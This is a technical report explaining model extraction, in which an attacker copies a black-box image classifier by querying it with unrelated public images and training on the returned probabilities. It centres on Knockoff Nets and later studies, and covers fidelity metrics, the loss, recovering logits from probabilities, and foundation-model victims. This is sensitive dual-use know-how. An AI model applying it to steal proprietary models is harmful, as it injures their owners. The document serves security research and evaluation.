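# Copying a classifier from its probability outputs using public data from a different distribution

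## The attack setting and how a copy is judged

In model stealing, also called model extraction, an attacker copies a machine-learning model that they can use but cannot look inside. The attacker sends the model inputs, records the outputs, and trains a second model on the recorded pairs. One version of the attack uses inputs from public datasets that have little or nothing to do with the original model's task.

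Suppose a company has trained a model to tell 200 bird species apart and sells access to it for a dollar or two per thousand images. A customer downloads a large public collection of everyday photographs (dogs, kitchens, trucks, occasionally a bird) and submits 60,000 of them. For each photograph, the service returns 200 probabilities, one per species. The customer then trains their own model to give the same probabilities for the same photographs, and the result is a decent bird classifier. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) carried out this experiment in *Knockoff Nets*, against a bird classifier they had trained themselves on about 6,000 labelled photographs.

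The classifier under attack is the *victim*, and the model the attacker trains to imitate it is the *copy*. Papers also call the copy a substitute, surrogate, clone, thief or knockoff. A *soft label* is the victim's full vector of class probabilities for one input, while a *hard label* is only the name or index of the top class. Inputs drawn from the distribution of the victim's training data are *in-distribution*, and all others are *out-of-distribution*. For a victim trained on bird photographs, out-of-distribution inputs include bird photographs from a different source as well as photographs of trucks. The attacker takes queries from a public collection called the *proxy dataset*. The queried inputs paired with the victim's answers form the *transfer set*, and the number of inputs the attacker may send is the *query budget*.

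*Class overlap*, the share of the victim's classes that also occur as classes in the proxy dataset, is a rough measure of how close the dataset is to the victim's task. Orekondy and colleagues drew some of their queries from ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. Its class overlap with the bird classifier was 1%, or two species out of 200. ImageNet also contains other birds, so a proxy dataset with low class overlap can still include images that resemble the victim's task.

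The attack also depends on a small fact about how classifiers produce their output. The last step of a typical network turns K raw scores z₁, …, z_K, known as logits, into probabilities with the softmax function:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

These K numbers always sum to one. Unless the designer has added a "none of these" class or a filter, a bird classifier given a photograph of a truck still assigns probabilities to sparrow and gull, which the attacker can record.

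### What the attacker knows

The attacker in *Knockoff Nets* knows very little about the victim model. The attacker can learn the input format (an image of some size) and the number of outputs by using the interface, but has no access to the owner's training and test data and doesn't know the model's architecture or training settings. The attacker also doesn't know what the classes mean, so output 37 could be a species of sparrow or a stage of eye disease. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), which re-examined the attack, adds the purpose of the service to these unknowns.

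That last assumption is stricter than necessary in practice, since most services show the class names. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, note that an attacker can generally work out the classes by sending queries and looking at the predictions. Orekondy and colleagues knew what the outputs meant when they attacked a commercial face-analysis service. They also could not use arbitrary photographs, because the service returned probabilities for each face, so an image without a face would have wasted a query.

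Interfaces differ in how much they give away. Jagielski and colleagues list five levels:

- the top label alone
- the top label with its probability
- the k highest probabilities with their labels
- all K probabilities
- the raw logits

An attacker who collects soft labels is working at the fourth level.

Orekondy and colleagues started their copies from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so the copies already had a general ability to process images. An attacker who starts from random parameters is in a weaker position.

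### Neighbouring methods

Training one network on another's outputs is an old technique. In ordinary *knowledge distillation*, the owner of a large "teacher" network trains a smaller "student" using the original training images, their true labels and the teacher's logits. The attacker has none of these. Papers name these attacks differently, which can be misleading. *DeepTracer* (2025) uses "distillation-based stealing" when the attacker has the victim's whole training set without the labels, and "cross-dataset stealing" when the attacker queries with a different dataset.

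In a *hard-label attack*, the attacker sees only the top class. *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks* (2025) describes one in which the attacker queries a medical classifier with public images of the same modality, so the proxy data are out-of-distribution but fairly close to the task.

A *data-free attack* uses no proxy dataset. Instead, a second network, the generator, produces artificial queries and learns during the attack which ones are useful. According to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), this takes millions of queries, compared with thousands for *Knockoff Nets*. Some papers also use the term for attacks that train the generator on real public images beforehand. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) accept that usage in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, a study of how researchers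 design and evaluate these attacks, but they point out that such an attacker needs the same data as one who sends the public images directly to the victim.

### Why anyone would do it

Jagielski and colleagues divide attackers into those motivated by theft and those motivated by reconnaissance. A thief wants a working bird classifier without paying for photographs and ornithologists to label them, and perhaps without paying the owner for every future prediction.

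The scout copies the victim in order to attack it. One way is to use *adversarial examples*, which are inputs with small, deliberately chosen changes that make a classifier err. These changes are much easier to find when the scout has the model's parameters, as it does for the copy. Many of the examples that fool the copy also fool the victim, a property called *transferability*. A close copy also helps a scout learn whether a particular record was in the victim's training data.

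If the victim misclassifies a house finch as a purple finch, the thief would prefer a copy that labels the bird correctly, while the scout wants one that makes the same mistake.

### Where the attack came from

Research on copying models through paid interfaces grew quickly after *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). The attacker in that paper needs no natural data. Logistic regression, for example, is a simple two-class model that computes the probability of a class as σ(w·x + β), where x is a list of d input values, σ is a fixed S-shaped function, and the d weights w and the offset β are secret. Applying the inverse of σ to a returned probability gives w·x + β, which is a linear equation in d + 1 unknowns. The attacker can therefore solve for the whole model with d + 1 made-up inputs, provided none is redundant. This took 41 queries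 on average on the paper's two-class datasets. Copying a small neural network with 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on about 99.96% of test data. The attacker assumes the type of model and knows no more about the training data than the service discloses. The attack works very well with random inputs and a few thousand unknowns, but image classifiers have millions of parameters.

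In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), presented at a conference in 2017, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues copied a classifier in order to attack it. They trained a substitute on a synthetic dataset labelled by the victim, used the substitute to craft adversarial examples, and found that the victim, a classifier hosted by MetaMind, misclassified 84.24% of them. The attacker does not have the victim's training set but does have some task data. *D-ADD* (2025) describes attacks of this family as starting from a small number of seed images from the victim's training data and perturbing them repeatedly to make more. Copies made this way have rather low accuracy, as *D-ADD* also notes, because the aim is to approximate where the victim's decisions change, but the attack still works.

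In *Copycat CNN*, Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018) doubted that Tramèr's approach would scale to deep networks, and asked whether a deep network could be copied with images from outside its problem domain. Their proxy dataset held over three million images from two large public collections, ImageNet and Microsoft COCO. They replaced the original labels with only the victim's top class for each image. On three tasks (facial expressions, general objects, and pedestrian crossings in satellite images), the copies reached at least 93.7% of the victim's performance. The victim and copy had the same architecture, which a real attacker could not count on.

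*Knockoff Nets* appeared as a preprint at the end of the same year and at CVPR in 2019. Its attacker also queries with public images chosen without knowledge of the victim's data, but records soft labels. Orekondy and colleagues also tried copies whose architecture differed from the victim's. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker queried first with made-up lists of numbers, and later with a few real images from the victim's task. By 2019, the attacker was assumed to use any large collection of photographs available for download.

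### Accuracy and fidelity

Judging a copy takes a test set of N inputs x₁, …, x_N with true labels y₁, …, y_N. Write v(x) for the victim's top class on input x and c(x) for the copy's. Then

accuracy of the copy = (1/N) Σᵢ 1{c(xᵢ) = yᵢ}

relative accuracy = accuracy of the copy / accuracy of the victim

fidelity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1{c(xᵢ) = v(xᵢ)}

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 if it is false. Accuracy is the thief's measure and fidelity the scout's. True labels don't enter into fidelity, so an attacker can estimate it by setting aside some queries and checking the copy against the victim's answers. Estimating accuracy needs labelled examples of the task, which the attacker may not have.

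Relative accuracy lets us compare copies of victims that differ in quality, but it can overstate how much a copy has learned when there are few classes. One victim in *Knockoff Nets* grades diabetic eye disease on five levels and is right 58.1% of the time on a balanced test set. A copy that guessed at random would be right 20% of the time, which is a relative accuracy of 0.34.

Accuracy is a weaker guide to fidelity than one might think, and the limits are easy to work out. Suppose the victim is right on a share a of the test inputs, the copy is right on a share b, and both are right on a share t.

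- Where both are right, they agree. This contributes t.
- Where exactly one is right, they disagree. This is a share a + b − 2t.
- Where both are wrong, they may have picked the same wrong class or different ones. This is the remaining share, 1 − a − b + t.

Fidelity is therefore at least t and at most t + (1 − a − b + t) = 1 − a − b + 2t. Now t itself can vary. It cannot exceed the smaller of a and b, and it cannot fall below a + b − 1, because two sets that together cover more than the whole have to overlap by the excess. Putting the smallest t into the lower expression and the largest t into the upper one gives

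max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ fidelity ≤ 1 − |a − b|

(With only two classes, two wrong answers are always the same wrong answer, and the lower limit becomes |a + b − 1|.)

If a victim classifies 800 of 1,000 test photographs correctly and its copy classifies 750 correctly, fidelity can lie anywhere from 55% to 95%. The two agree on only 550 photographs if they never make a mistake on the same one, because the copy's 250 mistakes and the victim's 200 are then all disagreements. They agree on 950 if the copy repeats each of the victim's 200 mistakes exactly and makes 50 others. If the mistakes fell independently of each other, fidelity would be between 60% and 65%.

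A copy with high fidelity must have an accuracy close to the victim's, though the converse does not hold. Rearranging the upper limit on fidelity gives |a − b| ≤ 1 − fidelity, so a copy with 95% fidelity to a victim with 80% accuracy has an accuracy between 75% and 85%.

*Knockoff Nets*, an early study, measured accuracy and relative accuracy but not fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy and the victim agree. On birds, with ImageNet as the proxy dataset and randomly chosen queries, the victim scored 76.5% and the copy 68.0%, which is compatible with any fidelity from 44.5% to 91.5%. This is a good result for an attacker who wants an accurate classifier, but it leaves open how closely the copy matches the victim, which matters to an attacker who wants to learn how the victim behaves.

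When researchers report both accuracy and fidelity, fidelity tends to be well inside its limits. Jagielski and colleagues used 4,000 queries and many unlabelled in-distribution images to attack a victim with 95.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Their copy had 93.29% accuracy, so its fidelity had to be between 89.0% and 97.5%, and it was 93.99%.

### Agreement on what, and how close

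Fidelity depends on the inputs used to measure it. Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker the victim's exact training images, from the clothing dataset Fashion-MNIST, and had the victim label them. The copy's fidelity was 93.4% on ordinary test images, 67.1% on adversarial examples and 60.2% on random noise. When they also matched the victim's random starting parameters and the order of its training images, fidelity on test images rose only to 93.7%. The remaining randomness came from the graphics processor's arithmetic, and training is apparently too noisy to produce the same function twice.

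The 93.4% is specific to that experiment, where test accuracy was only about 90%, but later work sometimes repeats it as a general maximum. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024), for example, gives it without naming the dataset. Jagielski and colleagues also reached a fidelity of 97.61% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers where the victim was right 97.36% of the time. In general, copies disagree with their victims mostly on unusual inputs, and an easy test set has few of those.

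Fidelity also ignores everything but the top class. A finer measure, which Tramèr and colleagues used, is the total variation distance between the victim's probability vector p and the copy's vector q:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

The total variation distance between the victim's and the copy's probability vectors is 0 when the vectors are identical and 1 when they put all their probability on different classes. Suppose the victim gives three species the probabilities 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05. A copy that returns 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 agrees on the top class and counts as faithful, yet the distance is 0.43. A copy that returns 0.47, 0.48 and 0.05 counts as a disagreement, though the distance is only 0.08. Averaged over a test set, the distance measures how closely the copy matches the victim's probabilities and not only its top classes, which matters to a scout who relies on the victim's confidence.

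A more recent objection to relying on a single fidelity figure is that many different copies could have the same one. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, extracted copies of classifiers trained on US census data and made thousands of variants of each copy by randomly switching off between 1% and 10% of the network's units. When the task was predicting income and at most 3% of units were off, the most deviant variant differed from the reference copy on 8% to 10% of people, but between 20% and 74% of people received a different prediction from at least one variant. Measures of fairness between racial groups also varied among the variants.

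The larger range includes everyone whose prediction changes in at least one of 5,000 variants, so it grows with the number of variants. These are also variants of one copy, not copies from separate attacks. The 8% to 10% range is a better guide to how far two similar-looking copies might differ. A difference of that size would matter to a thief who plans to sell loan decisions, but probably not to one who wants to sort holiday photographs of birds.

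### What studies should report

Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers on stealing the behaviour of models and compared in detail the 47 that dealt with image classifiers. No measure of success appeared in all 47. When they sorted the papers by what the attacker knows about the victim's data, outputs and architecture, no group of attacks with matching assumptions had more than 11 members. When one attack is said to beat another, the attackers often started with different advantages.

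To measure success, they advise reporting both accuracy and fidelity, and always giving the victim's accuracy next to the copy's. The test set should stay as published, because some researchers use part of it as query data, which makes even small differences between attacks hard to interpret. They are more cautious about transferability. Among 12 papers that measured it, the permitted size of the adversarial change ranged from 0.01 to 0.9, and larger changes make transfer easier, so the scores can't be compared.

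An evaluation should state how many queries the attack used, rather than the maximum it was allowed, and relate that number to the difficulty of the task, for instance by dividing it by the size of the victim's training set. Examples that the victim labels for checking the copy during training should count towards the query budget. The 60,000 queries against the bird classifier come to about ten per training photograph.

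Two further recommendations apply directly to attacks with proxy data. Researchers should check the proxy dataset for unintended overlap with the victim's training or test data, and they should report whether the copy started from a pre-trained network and, if so, what data that network was trained on. Of the 47 papers, 29 did not make the copy's initial parameters clear. If a copy was pre-trained on ImageNet and then learned from ImageNet queries, some of its accuracy may come from the pre-training.

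## How the copy is trained

With randomly chosen queries, the attack in *Knockoff Nets* is ordinary supervised training, except that the labels come from the victim and not from a person. Against the bird classifier it goes like this:

1. The attacker picks a proxy dataset, say ImageNet.
2. They draw B images from it at random, without replacement, so that no query repeats an earlier one.
3. They send each image to the victim and store the probability vector that comes back. The B stored pairs are the transfer set.
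4. They choose an architecture for the copy and give it as many outputs as the victim has, here 200.
5. They train the copy to return the stored vector for each stored image.
6. A researcher then measures the copy's accuracy on the victim's held-out test images.

A real attacker has to stop at step 5, because the test images belong to the owner. Orekondy and colleagues also lacked the owner's test images when they attacked the commercial face-analysis service, so they collected the service's annotations on about 5,000 images, screened them by hand and used the result as a test set.

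Random drawing does not take into account what the images show, so the bird classifier may receive thousands of photos of dogs. But it lets the attacker finish all the querying before training starts. They can then train any number of different copies on the same transfer set, and each extra copy takes more computing time but no more queries. The paper also tries a sampler that learns from the classifier's answers which kinds of image to send.

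### The reported settings

The main experiments use ResNet-34, a 34-layer convolutional network, for both the victim and the copy. Both are trained with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights slightly after each small batch of images.

| Setting | Victim | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | pretrained on ImageNet | pretrained on ImageNet |
| Labels | human annotations | the victim's probabilities |
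| Passes over the data | 200 | 100 |
| Momentum | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.1 (0.01 for eye disease) | 0.01 |
| Learning-rate schedule | divide by 10 every 60 passes | divide by 10 every 60 passes |
| Image preparation | random 224×224 crops and flips | resize to 256×256, take the central 224×224 |

The settings in the copy's column come from the supplement, where Orekondy and colleagues list them under their adaptive sampler and say the copy is trained "from scratch" on the finished transfer set. Elsewhere they say that victims and copies started from ImageNet weights. Most likely, they discarded the working copy from the querying phase and started again from the ImageNet weights.

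The fixed central crop makes sense for this attack because the stored vector is presumably the victim's output for that crop. A random crop would pair the vector with an image the victim never processed.

The copies of all four victims used the same training settings. This makes the results more believable as an attack, since an attacker without test images has little to tune the settings on. The owner of the eye-disease classifier did need to adjust its training, because the largest class in its training data has 30 times as many images as the smallest. Giving the rare classes more weight raised the victim's accuracy by about 8 percentage points. The copy used an unweighted loss, so any benefit from the weighting could reach it only through the victim's probabilities.

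### The loss and its gradient

Write p for the victim's probability vector on one image and q for the copy's. The copy's loss on that image is the cross-entropy

L(p, q) = −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ

with natural logarithms, and training lowers its average over the transfer set. If the victim put all its probability on one class, this would be the usual classification loss, −log q for that class. With a soft label, every class contributes in proportion to the probability that the victim gave it.

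Adding and subtracting Σₖ pₖ log pₖ splits the loss in two:

−Σₖ pₖ log qₖ = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ + Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

The first term on the right is the *entropy* of the victim's vector, which is large when the victim spreads its probability over many classes. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL divergence) from p to q, which is zero when the vectors are identical and positive otherwise. Training changes q but not p, so the entropy is constant. Minimising the cross-entropy is therefore the same as minimising the KL divergence, as Orekondy and colleagues point out in the preprint.

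Suppose the victim returns (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) for a photograph and the half-trained copy returns (0.50, 0.30, 0.20). Then

- cross-entropy = −0.70 log 0.50 − 0.20 log 0.30 − 0.10 log 0.20 = 0.887
- entropy = −0.70 log 0.70 − 0.20 log 0.20 − 0.10 log 0.10 = 0.802
- KL divergence = 0.887 − 0.802 = 0.085

Over 90% of this loss would remain even if the copy were perfect. An attacker who watches only the cross-entropy could easily conclude that training had failed, particularly when the victim's predictions on the proxy images are uncertain. The attacker can instead compute the victim's average entropy from the stored vectors and subtract it from the cross-entropy, which gives zero for a perfect copy.

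To see how the loss changes the copy, write s₁, …, s_K for the copy's logits, so that qₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). Since the pₖ sum to one, the loss becomes

L = −Σₖ pₖ sₖ + log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

and its derivative with respect to each logit is very simple:

∂L/∂sₖ = qₖ − pₖ

In the example, the gradient is (−0.20, +0.10, +0.10). Gradient descent moves against it, so the first logit goes up and the other two go down. If the logits moved by these amounts, the copy's new output would be about (0.57, 0.26, 0.17) and the KL divergence would fall from 0.085 to 0.036. In a real network, training changes the weights, in much smaller steps. The same weights also have to produce the outputs for all the other images in the transfer set.

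### What the attacker has to do without

In ordinary knowledge distillation, the student's loss has two parts, which Orekondy and colleagues write in roughly this form:

λ₁ · L(true label, student) + λ₂ · L(softened teacher, softened student)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part counts. "Softened" means dividing the logits by a number τ, the *temperature*, before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. The paper's attacker doesn't have the true labels, so it can't use the first part, and doesn't have the victim's logits, so τ stays at 1.

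A photograph of a truck has no correct bird species, so the missing labels cannot be supplied. ImageNet's own labels don't help, because labels such as "fire engine" are not among the victim's 200 outputs. With nothing to check the victim's answers against, the copy trains on all of them, right or wrong.

The missing logits matter less than the paper's description suggests. Taking the logarithm of the victim's softmax output gives

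log pₖ = zₖ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the subtracted term is the same for every class. An attacker with all K probabilities therefore knows all K logits up to one shared constant, and a shared constant has no effect on softmax. They can even compute the softened vector for any temperature, as pₖ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ). At τ = 2, the victim's (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) becomes about (0.52, 0.28, 0.20). This does require precise probabilities. If the service rounds a small one to zero, its logarithm no longer exists.

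An attacker could therefore train on recovered logits instead of probabilities. They would subtract the mean from each model's log-probabilities to remove the unknown constant, and use half the squared difference between the centred values as the loss. In the running example, the centred values are (1.07, −0.19, −0.88) for the victim and (0.48, −0.04, −0.44) for the copy. The gradient is the copy's values minus the victim's, about (−0.59, +0.15, +0.44).

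Cross-entropy responds to the difference between the copy's probability and the victim's, while the loss on recovered logits responds to their ratio. Cross-entropy gives the second and third classes the same push, because the copy's probability is 0.10 too high on both. The logit loss gives the third class nearly three times the push of the second, because the copy's 0.20 on the third is double the victim's 0.10, while its 0.30 on the second is only one and a half times the victim's 0.20.

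This effect is large with 200 species. If the victim gives a warbler a probability of 0.0001 and the copy gives it 0.001, the cross-entropy gradient on that logit is only 0.0009, but the log-probabilities differ by 2.3. A logit loss would make the copy match the victim's whole ranking of unlikely species, and raising the temperature has a similar effect. That helps if the ranking reflects real resemblances between birds and hurts if it is mostly noise. Orekondy and colleagues trained only on the probabilities as returned, so we can't tell which from their results.

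### Choosing an architecture

Orekondy and colleagues tested how much it matters whether the attacker knows the victim's architecture. They trained two victims on Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects in 256 categories. One was a ResNet-34 and the other a VGG-16, an older convolutional network with a different design. They then used up to 40,000 queries to copy each victim with seven architectures: AlexNet, VGG-16, four ResNets with 18 to 101 layers, and DenseNet-161.

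A mismatch between the copy's architecture and the victim's did little harm. ResNet-34 copies of the VGG-16 victim did about as well as VGG-16 copies of the ResNet-34 victim. The choice of architecture for the copy mattered more. Of the seven, AlexNet, the oldest and shallowest, did worst, and ResNet-101 and DenseNet-161 did best. The paper concludes that a more complex copy is better, whereas distillation usually aims for a smaller model.

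"Complex" can't mean the number of parameters, since AlexNet has around 60 million and DenseNet-161 has fewer than 30 million. The networks that did well are deeper and more recent, and they are also better ImageNet classifiers. If all seven started from ImageNet weights, as the paper's general procedure implies, the better copies also started with better features, and the experiment can't separate the effect of those features from the effect of the architecture.

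The larger network's advantage also disappeared on the commercial face-analysis service, where ResNet-34 and ResNet-101 copies performed about equally well. Orekondy and colleagues take this to mean that ResNet-34 was already sufficient for that task.

### How much comes from the starting weights

Most layers of a pretrained image classifier turn the image into a list of numbers, called *features*, which respond to things like textures, shapes and parts of objects. The last layer turns the features into one logit per class. Pretraining on ImageNet supplies a good set of features, so a classifier trained on only 6,000 bird photographs doesn't have to learn from them how to detect an edge or a feather.

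In the main *Knockoff Nets* experiments the victim and the copy began with the same features, and some of the match between them may come from that shared start. An extreme case shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose the owner keeps the pretrained layers frozen and trains only the last one, a practice known as *linear probing*, and suppose the attacker downloads the same pretrained network. For any image x, both models then compute the same d features f(x). The victim's probabilities satisfy

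log(pₖ / p₁) = (wₖ − w₁) · f(x) + (bₖ − b₁)

where wₖ and bₖ are the last layer's weights and offset for class k. For each class this is a linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, and one query supplies an equation for every class at once. ResNet-34 has 512 features, so 513 suitable images would be enough to solve for the victim's entire behaviour, with no training at all. It is the equation-solving attack of Tramèr and colleagues on logistic regression, moved to the last layer of a deep network.

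The *Knockoff Nets* victims were probably harder to copy than this. The paper mentions no frozen layers, and 200 passes of training will have moved each victim's features somewhat from where they started.

In a test described in their supplement, Orekondy and colleagues removed the shared starting weights. They trained three victims from random weights. One was a small network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The other two were ResNet-18 networks, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. Each copy had the same architecture as its victim. Some copies started from different random weights, and others from weights pretrained on the proxy dataset's own classification task.

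For the MNIST victim, copies with random starting weights recovered 0.98 of the victim's accuracy with every proxy dataset tried, including pictures of clothing and Japanese characters. The attack can therefore work without shared features. But digits are an easy task, and random starting weights worked much less well on CIFAR-10. After 50,000 queries, a copy with random starting weights reached 46.5% accuracy, compared with 78.9% for a pretrained copy. The paper describes these queries as coming from the victim's own distribution, but it lists CIFAR-100 and a reduced ImageNet as the proxy sets for this victim, so the wording is probably a slip.

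Those extra 32 points come from the copy having better features of its own. They can't come from features both models inherited from a common source, because the CIFAR-10 victim had no pretraining. The copy's pretraining also used the proxy dataset's public labels, so an attacker can benefit from labels unrelated to the victim's classes.

*Attackers Can Do Better* (2025), a broader study of what affects these attacks, found that copies trained from scratch did better against victims trained from scratch than against pretrained ones. An attacker without pretrained weights is therefore at a particular disadvantage against a pretrained victim, the kind most companies would build today.

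The starting weights also help to decide which of the many similarly faithful copies described by Baltz and colleagues the training arrives at.

### Foundation models as victims and copies

Many owners now build a classifier by adapting a *foundation model*, a large network pretrained on a very broad dataset. Raj and Varma (2024), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, asked whether this makes the classifier easier to copy. Their foundation models were mainly Vision Transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into patches and relate every patch to every other. They compared these ViTs, pretrained on a version of ImageNet with 14 million images, with four ResNets pretrained on the usual version with 1.2 million.

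The victim models classified CIFAR-10 photographs, 67 types of indoor scene (Indoor-67) or Caltech-256 objects. The attacker sent the victim 5,000 random ImageNet images and set aside 500 of the answers to choose training settings. The victim returned only hard labels, so the results are not directly comparable with those in *Knockoff Nets*. In the first experiment, the owner and the attacker both used linear probing, and the copy was always ViT-L/16, the largest model in the study, with 303 million parameters.

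The table gives the results for the smallest ResNet victim and the largest ViT victim. The last column, calculated for this report as a comparison, is the fidelity that the two accuracies would produce if the models' mistakes were unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong classes.

| Task | Victim | Victim accuracy | Copy accuracy | Fidelity | Fidelity if mistakes were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
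| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 80.74% | 82.97% | 73.20% | 67% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-L/16 | 97.61% | 94.53% | 94.28% | 92% |
| Indoor-67 | ResNet-18 | 54.70% | 36.87% | 40.22% | 21% |
| Indoor-67 | ViT-L/16 | 87.39% | 59.03% | 60.52% | 52% |
| Caltech-256 | ResNet-18 | 67.75% | 47.42% | 46.23% | 32% |
| Caltech-256 | ViT-L/16 | 94.13% | 62.83% | 62.94% | 59% |

Fidelity is 17 to 21 points higher for the ViT victims, and Raj and Varma conclude that foundation models are more vulnerable to stealing. They suggest that a strong pretrained network already separates the classes, so the last layer computes something simple. An attacker with an equally strong network then only needs to copy that layer. To support this, they plot the features that several pretrained networks produce for CIFAR-10 images. The ViT features form well-separated clusters by class, even though the networks had never trained on CIFAR-10,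 while the ResNet features are more mixed.

However, the numbers support a weaker conclusion for fidelity. In all three tasks, the gap between the two victims is smaller than the gap in the last column. Two models that are both usually right will often agree, whether or not one learned from the other. The assumption of unrelated mistakes is crude, since some photographs are hard for any model, but the comparison suggests that much of the higher fidelity comes from higher accuracy. The copies of the ViT victims don't seem to match their victims' peculiarities any more closely than the other copies do.

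For a thief the warning holds up better. On indoor scenes, querying the better victim raised the copy's accuracy from 37% to 59%.

In the first row of the table, the copy is surprisingly more accurate than the victim it learned from. The difference was larger still against a ResNet-34 victim on CIFAR-10, where the copy reached 88.92% accuracy and the victim 81.96%, with a fidelity of 77.85%. The copy's features were apparently good enough to avoid many of the victim's errors. This helps an attacker who wants to steal an accurate model, but it makes the copy less useful for studying those errors.

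A second set of experiments bears more directly on shared features. Here Raj and Varma gave the copy the same pretrained network as the victim, again with linear probing on both sides. For victims built on ViT-S/16, a small ViT with about 22 million parameters, the results can be set against those of the much larger ViT-L/16 copy:

| Task | Fidelity, ViT-S/16 copy | Fidelity, ViT-L/16 copy |
|---|---|---|
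| CIFAR-10 | 84.63% | 82.31% |
| Indoor-67 | 58.73% | 49.70% |
| Caltech-256 | 61.23% | 54.22% |

The copy that shared the victim's features was more faithful on every task, with a fourteenth of the parameters. Against ResNet-18 victims, however, the large ViT copy was more faithful on CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, and slightly less faithful on indoor scenes. When the victim has good features, sharing them seems to help the copy more than using a bigger network. There are not many popular pretrained networks, so an attacker could try several on one transfer set and keep whichever agrees best with the held-out answers.

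The choice of copy model mattered most against strong victims. On indoor scenes, a ResNet-34 copy of a ViT-B/16 victim reached a fidelity of 25.44%, while a ViT-L/16 copy reached 46.79%. Against smaller victims, ResNet-34 copies sometimes matched or beat ViT copies, especially on Indoor-67 and Caltech-256. The copies differed in training as well as architecture, because Raj and Varma trained every layer of the ResNets but only the last layer of the ViTs, which had also been pretrained on far more images.

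Linear probing also matters to the headline result, because it produces rather poor ResNet victims (80.74% on CIFAR-10). When the owner trained all the layers, the ResNet victims became much more accurate and most of the difference in fidelity disappeared. On CIFAR-10, the ViT-L/16 copy then had a fidelity of 93.96% to a ResNet-34 victim, 94.01% to ViT-S/16 and 91.06% to ViT-B/16. On Caltech-256, it matched a ResNet-101 victim (61.67%) more closely than a ViT-B/16 one (56.98%). Fidelity was clearly higher for ViT victims only on indoor scenes, although Raj and Varma read these results as again showing higher fidelity for ViT victims. A ResNet is therefore probably not much safer for an owner who trains the whole network.

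## What probability vectors add to plain labels

Raj and Varma's attacker saw only the victim's top class for each image, while the attacker of Orekondy and colleagues saw every probability. In theory, the probabilities give far more information. A hard label from a victim with K classes has K possible values, so it carries at most log₂ K bits. For 200 bird species that is 7.6 bits per query, so 60,000 queries yield at most 57 kilobytes. Labels reach that maximum only if the victim predicts every species equally often on the proxy dataset. If the victim answers "gadwall" for half of the images and spreads the rest evenly over the other 199 species, each label carries only 4.8 bits on average.

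A soft label contains K probabilities that sum to one, so K − 1 of them are free. They determine the differences between the victim's logits, because each difference is the logarithm of a ratio of two probabilities. The number of bits in a soft label depends on how many decimals the service returns. With three classes and two decimals, 5,151 possible vectors sum to exactly one, which is 12.3 bits, compared with 1.6 for a hard label.

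*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) notes that an attacker who gets only hard labels may still succeed by sending more queries. But we can't tell from a count of bits how many of them help to train a copy.

### An image that belongs to no class

Suppose the attacker sends the bird classifier a photograph of a brown dog lying in the grass. An invented answer might look like this:

| Species | Probability |
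|---|---|
| House wren | 0.09 |
| Brown thrasher | 0.08 |
| Song sparrow | 0.07 |
| Ruby-throated hummingbird | 0.0002 |
| The other 196 species together | 0.7598 |

The top class is close to arbitrary. The dog isn't a wren, and the wren's logit is only 0.12 above the thrasher's, so a slightly different crop could have put the thrasher first. The rest of the vector is much less arbitrary. The three leading species are all brown birds with streaks or bars, and the wren's logit is 6.1 above the hummingbird's. The victim evidently responded to something brown and textured, and not to anything like a hummingbird's shiny green back. The vector therefore contains information about how the victim recognises wrens, even though there's no wren in the picture.

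A hard label discards this information and also teaches the copy something false. Suppose the untrained copy gives every species a probability of 0.005. The gradients on three of the logits are as follows, where a negative value means that training raises the logit:

| Species | Gradient with the soft label | Gradient with the hard label |
|---|---|---|
| House wren | −0.085 | −0.995 |
| Brown thrasher | −0.075 | +0.005 |
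| Ruby-throated hummingbird | +0.0048 | +0.005 |

Training on the soft label raises the thrasher's logit almost as much as the wren's, while training on the hard label lowers it exactly as fast as the hummingbird's. From the hard label, the copy learns that brown fur is strong evidence for a wren and against a thrasher, which doesn't match the victim's behavior. Some of this error averages out over a large transfer set, because the victim will label other brown dogs as thrashers or sparrows. This is probably why hard labels work at all on unrelated images but need more queries.

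Real outputs can be just as spread out. Orekondy and colleagues show a random ImageNet image for which their victim model, a bird classifier, assigned 0.14 to gadwall (a duck), 0.13 to chuck-will's-widow (a nightjar) and 0.10 to Swainson's warbler. For another image it assigned 0.95 to cactus wren, so its outputs are not always this spread out.

In *Black-Box Dissector*, Wang and colleagues (2021) gave an ImageNet image to their victim model, a bird classifier, which assigned it probabilities of 0.1364 for Anna's hummingbird and 0.1165 for common yellowthroat. They then mapped which parts of the image had raised each probability. The regions differed for the two species, and each looked somewhat like the bird it supported. A copy trained only on the label "Anna's hummingbird" would learn nothing useful from the yellowthroat region. This is a single hand-picked example, but it shows that one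 vector can carry information about several parts of an image.

### How much of the vector a copy needs

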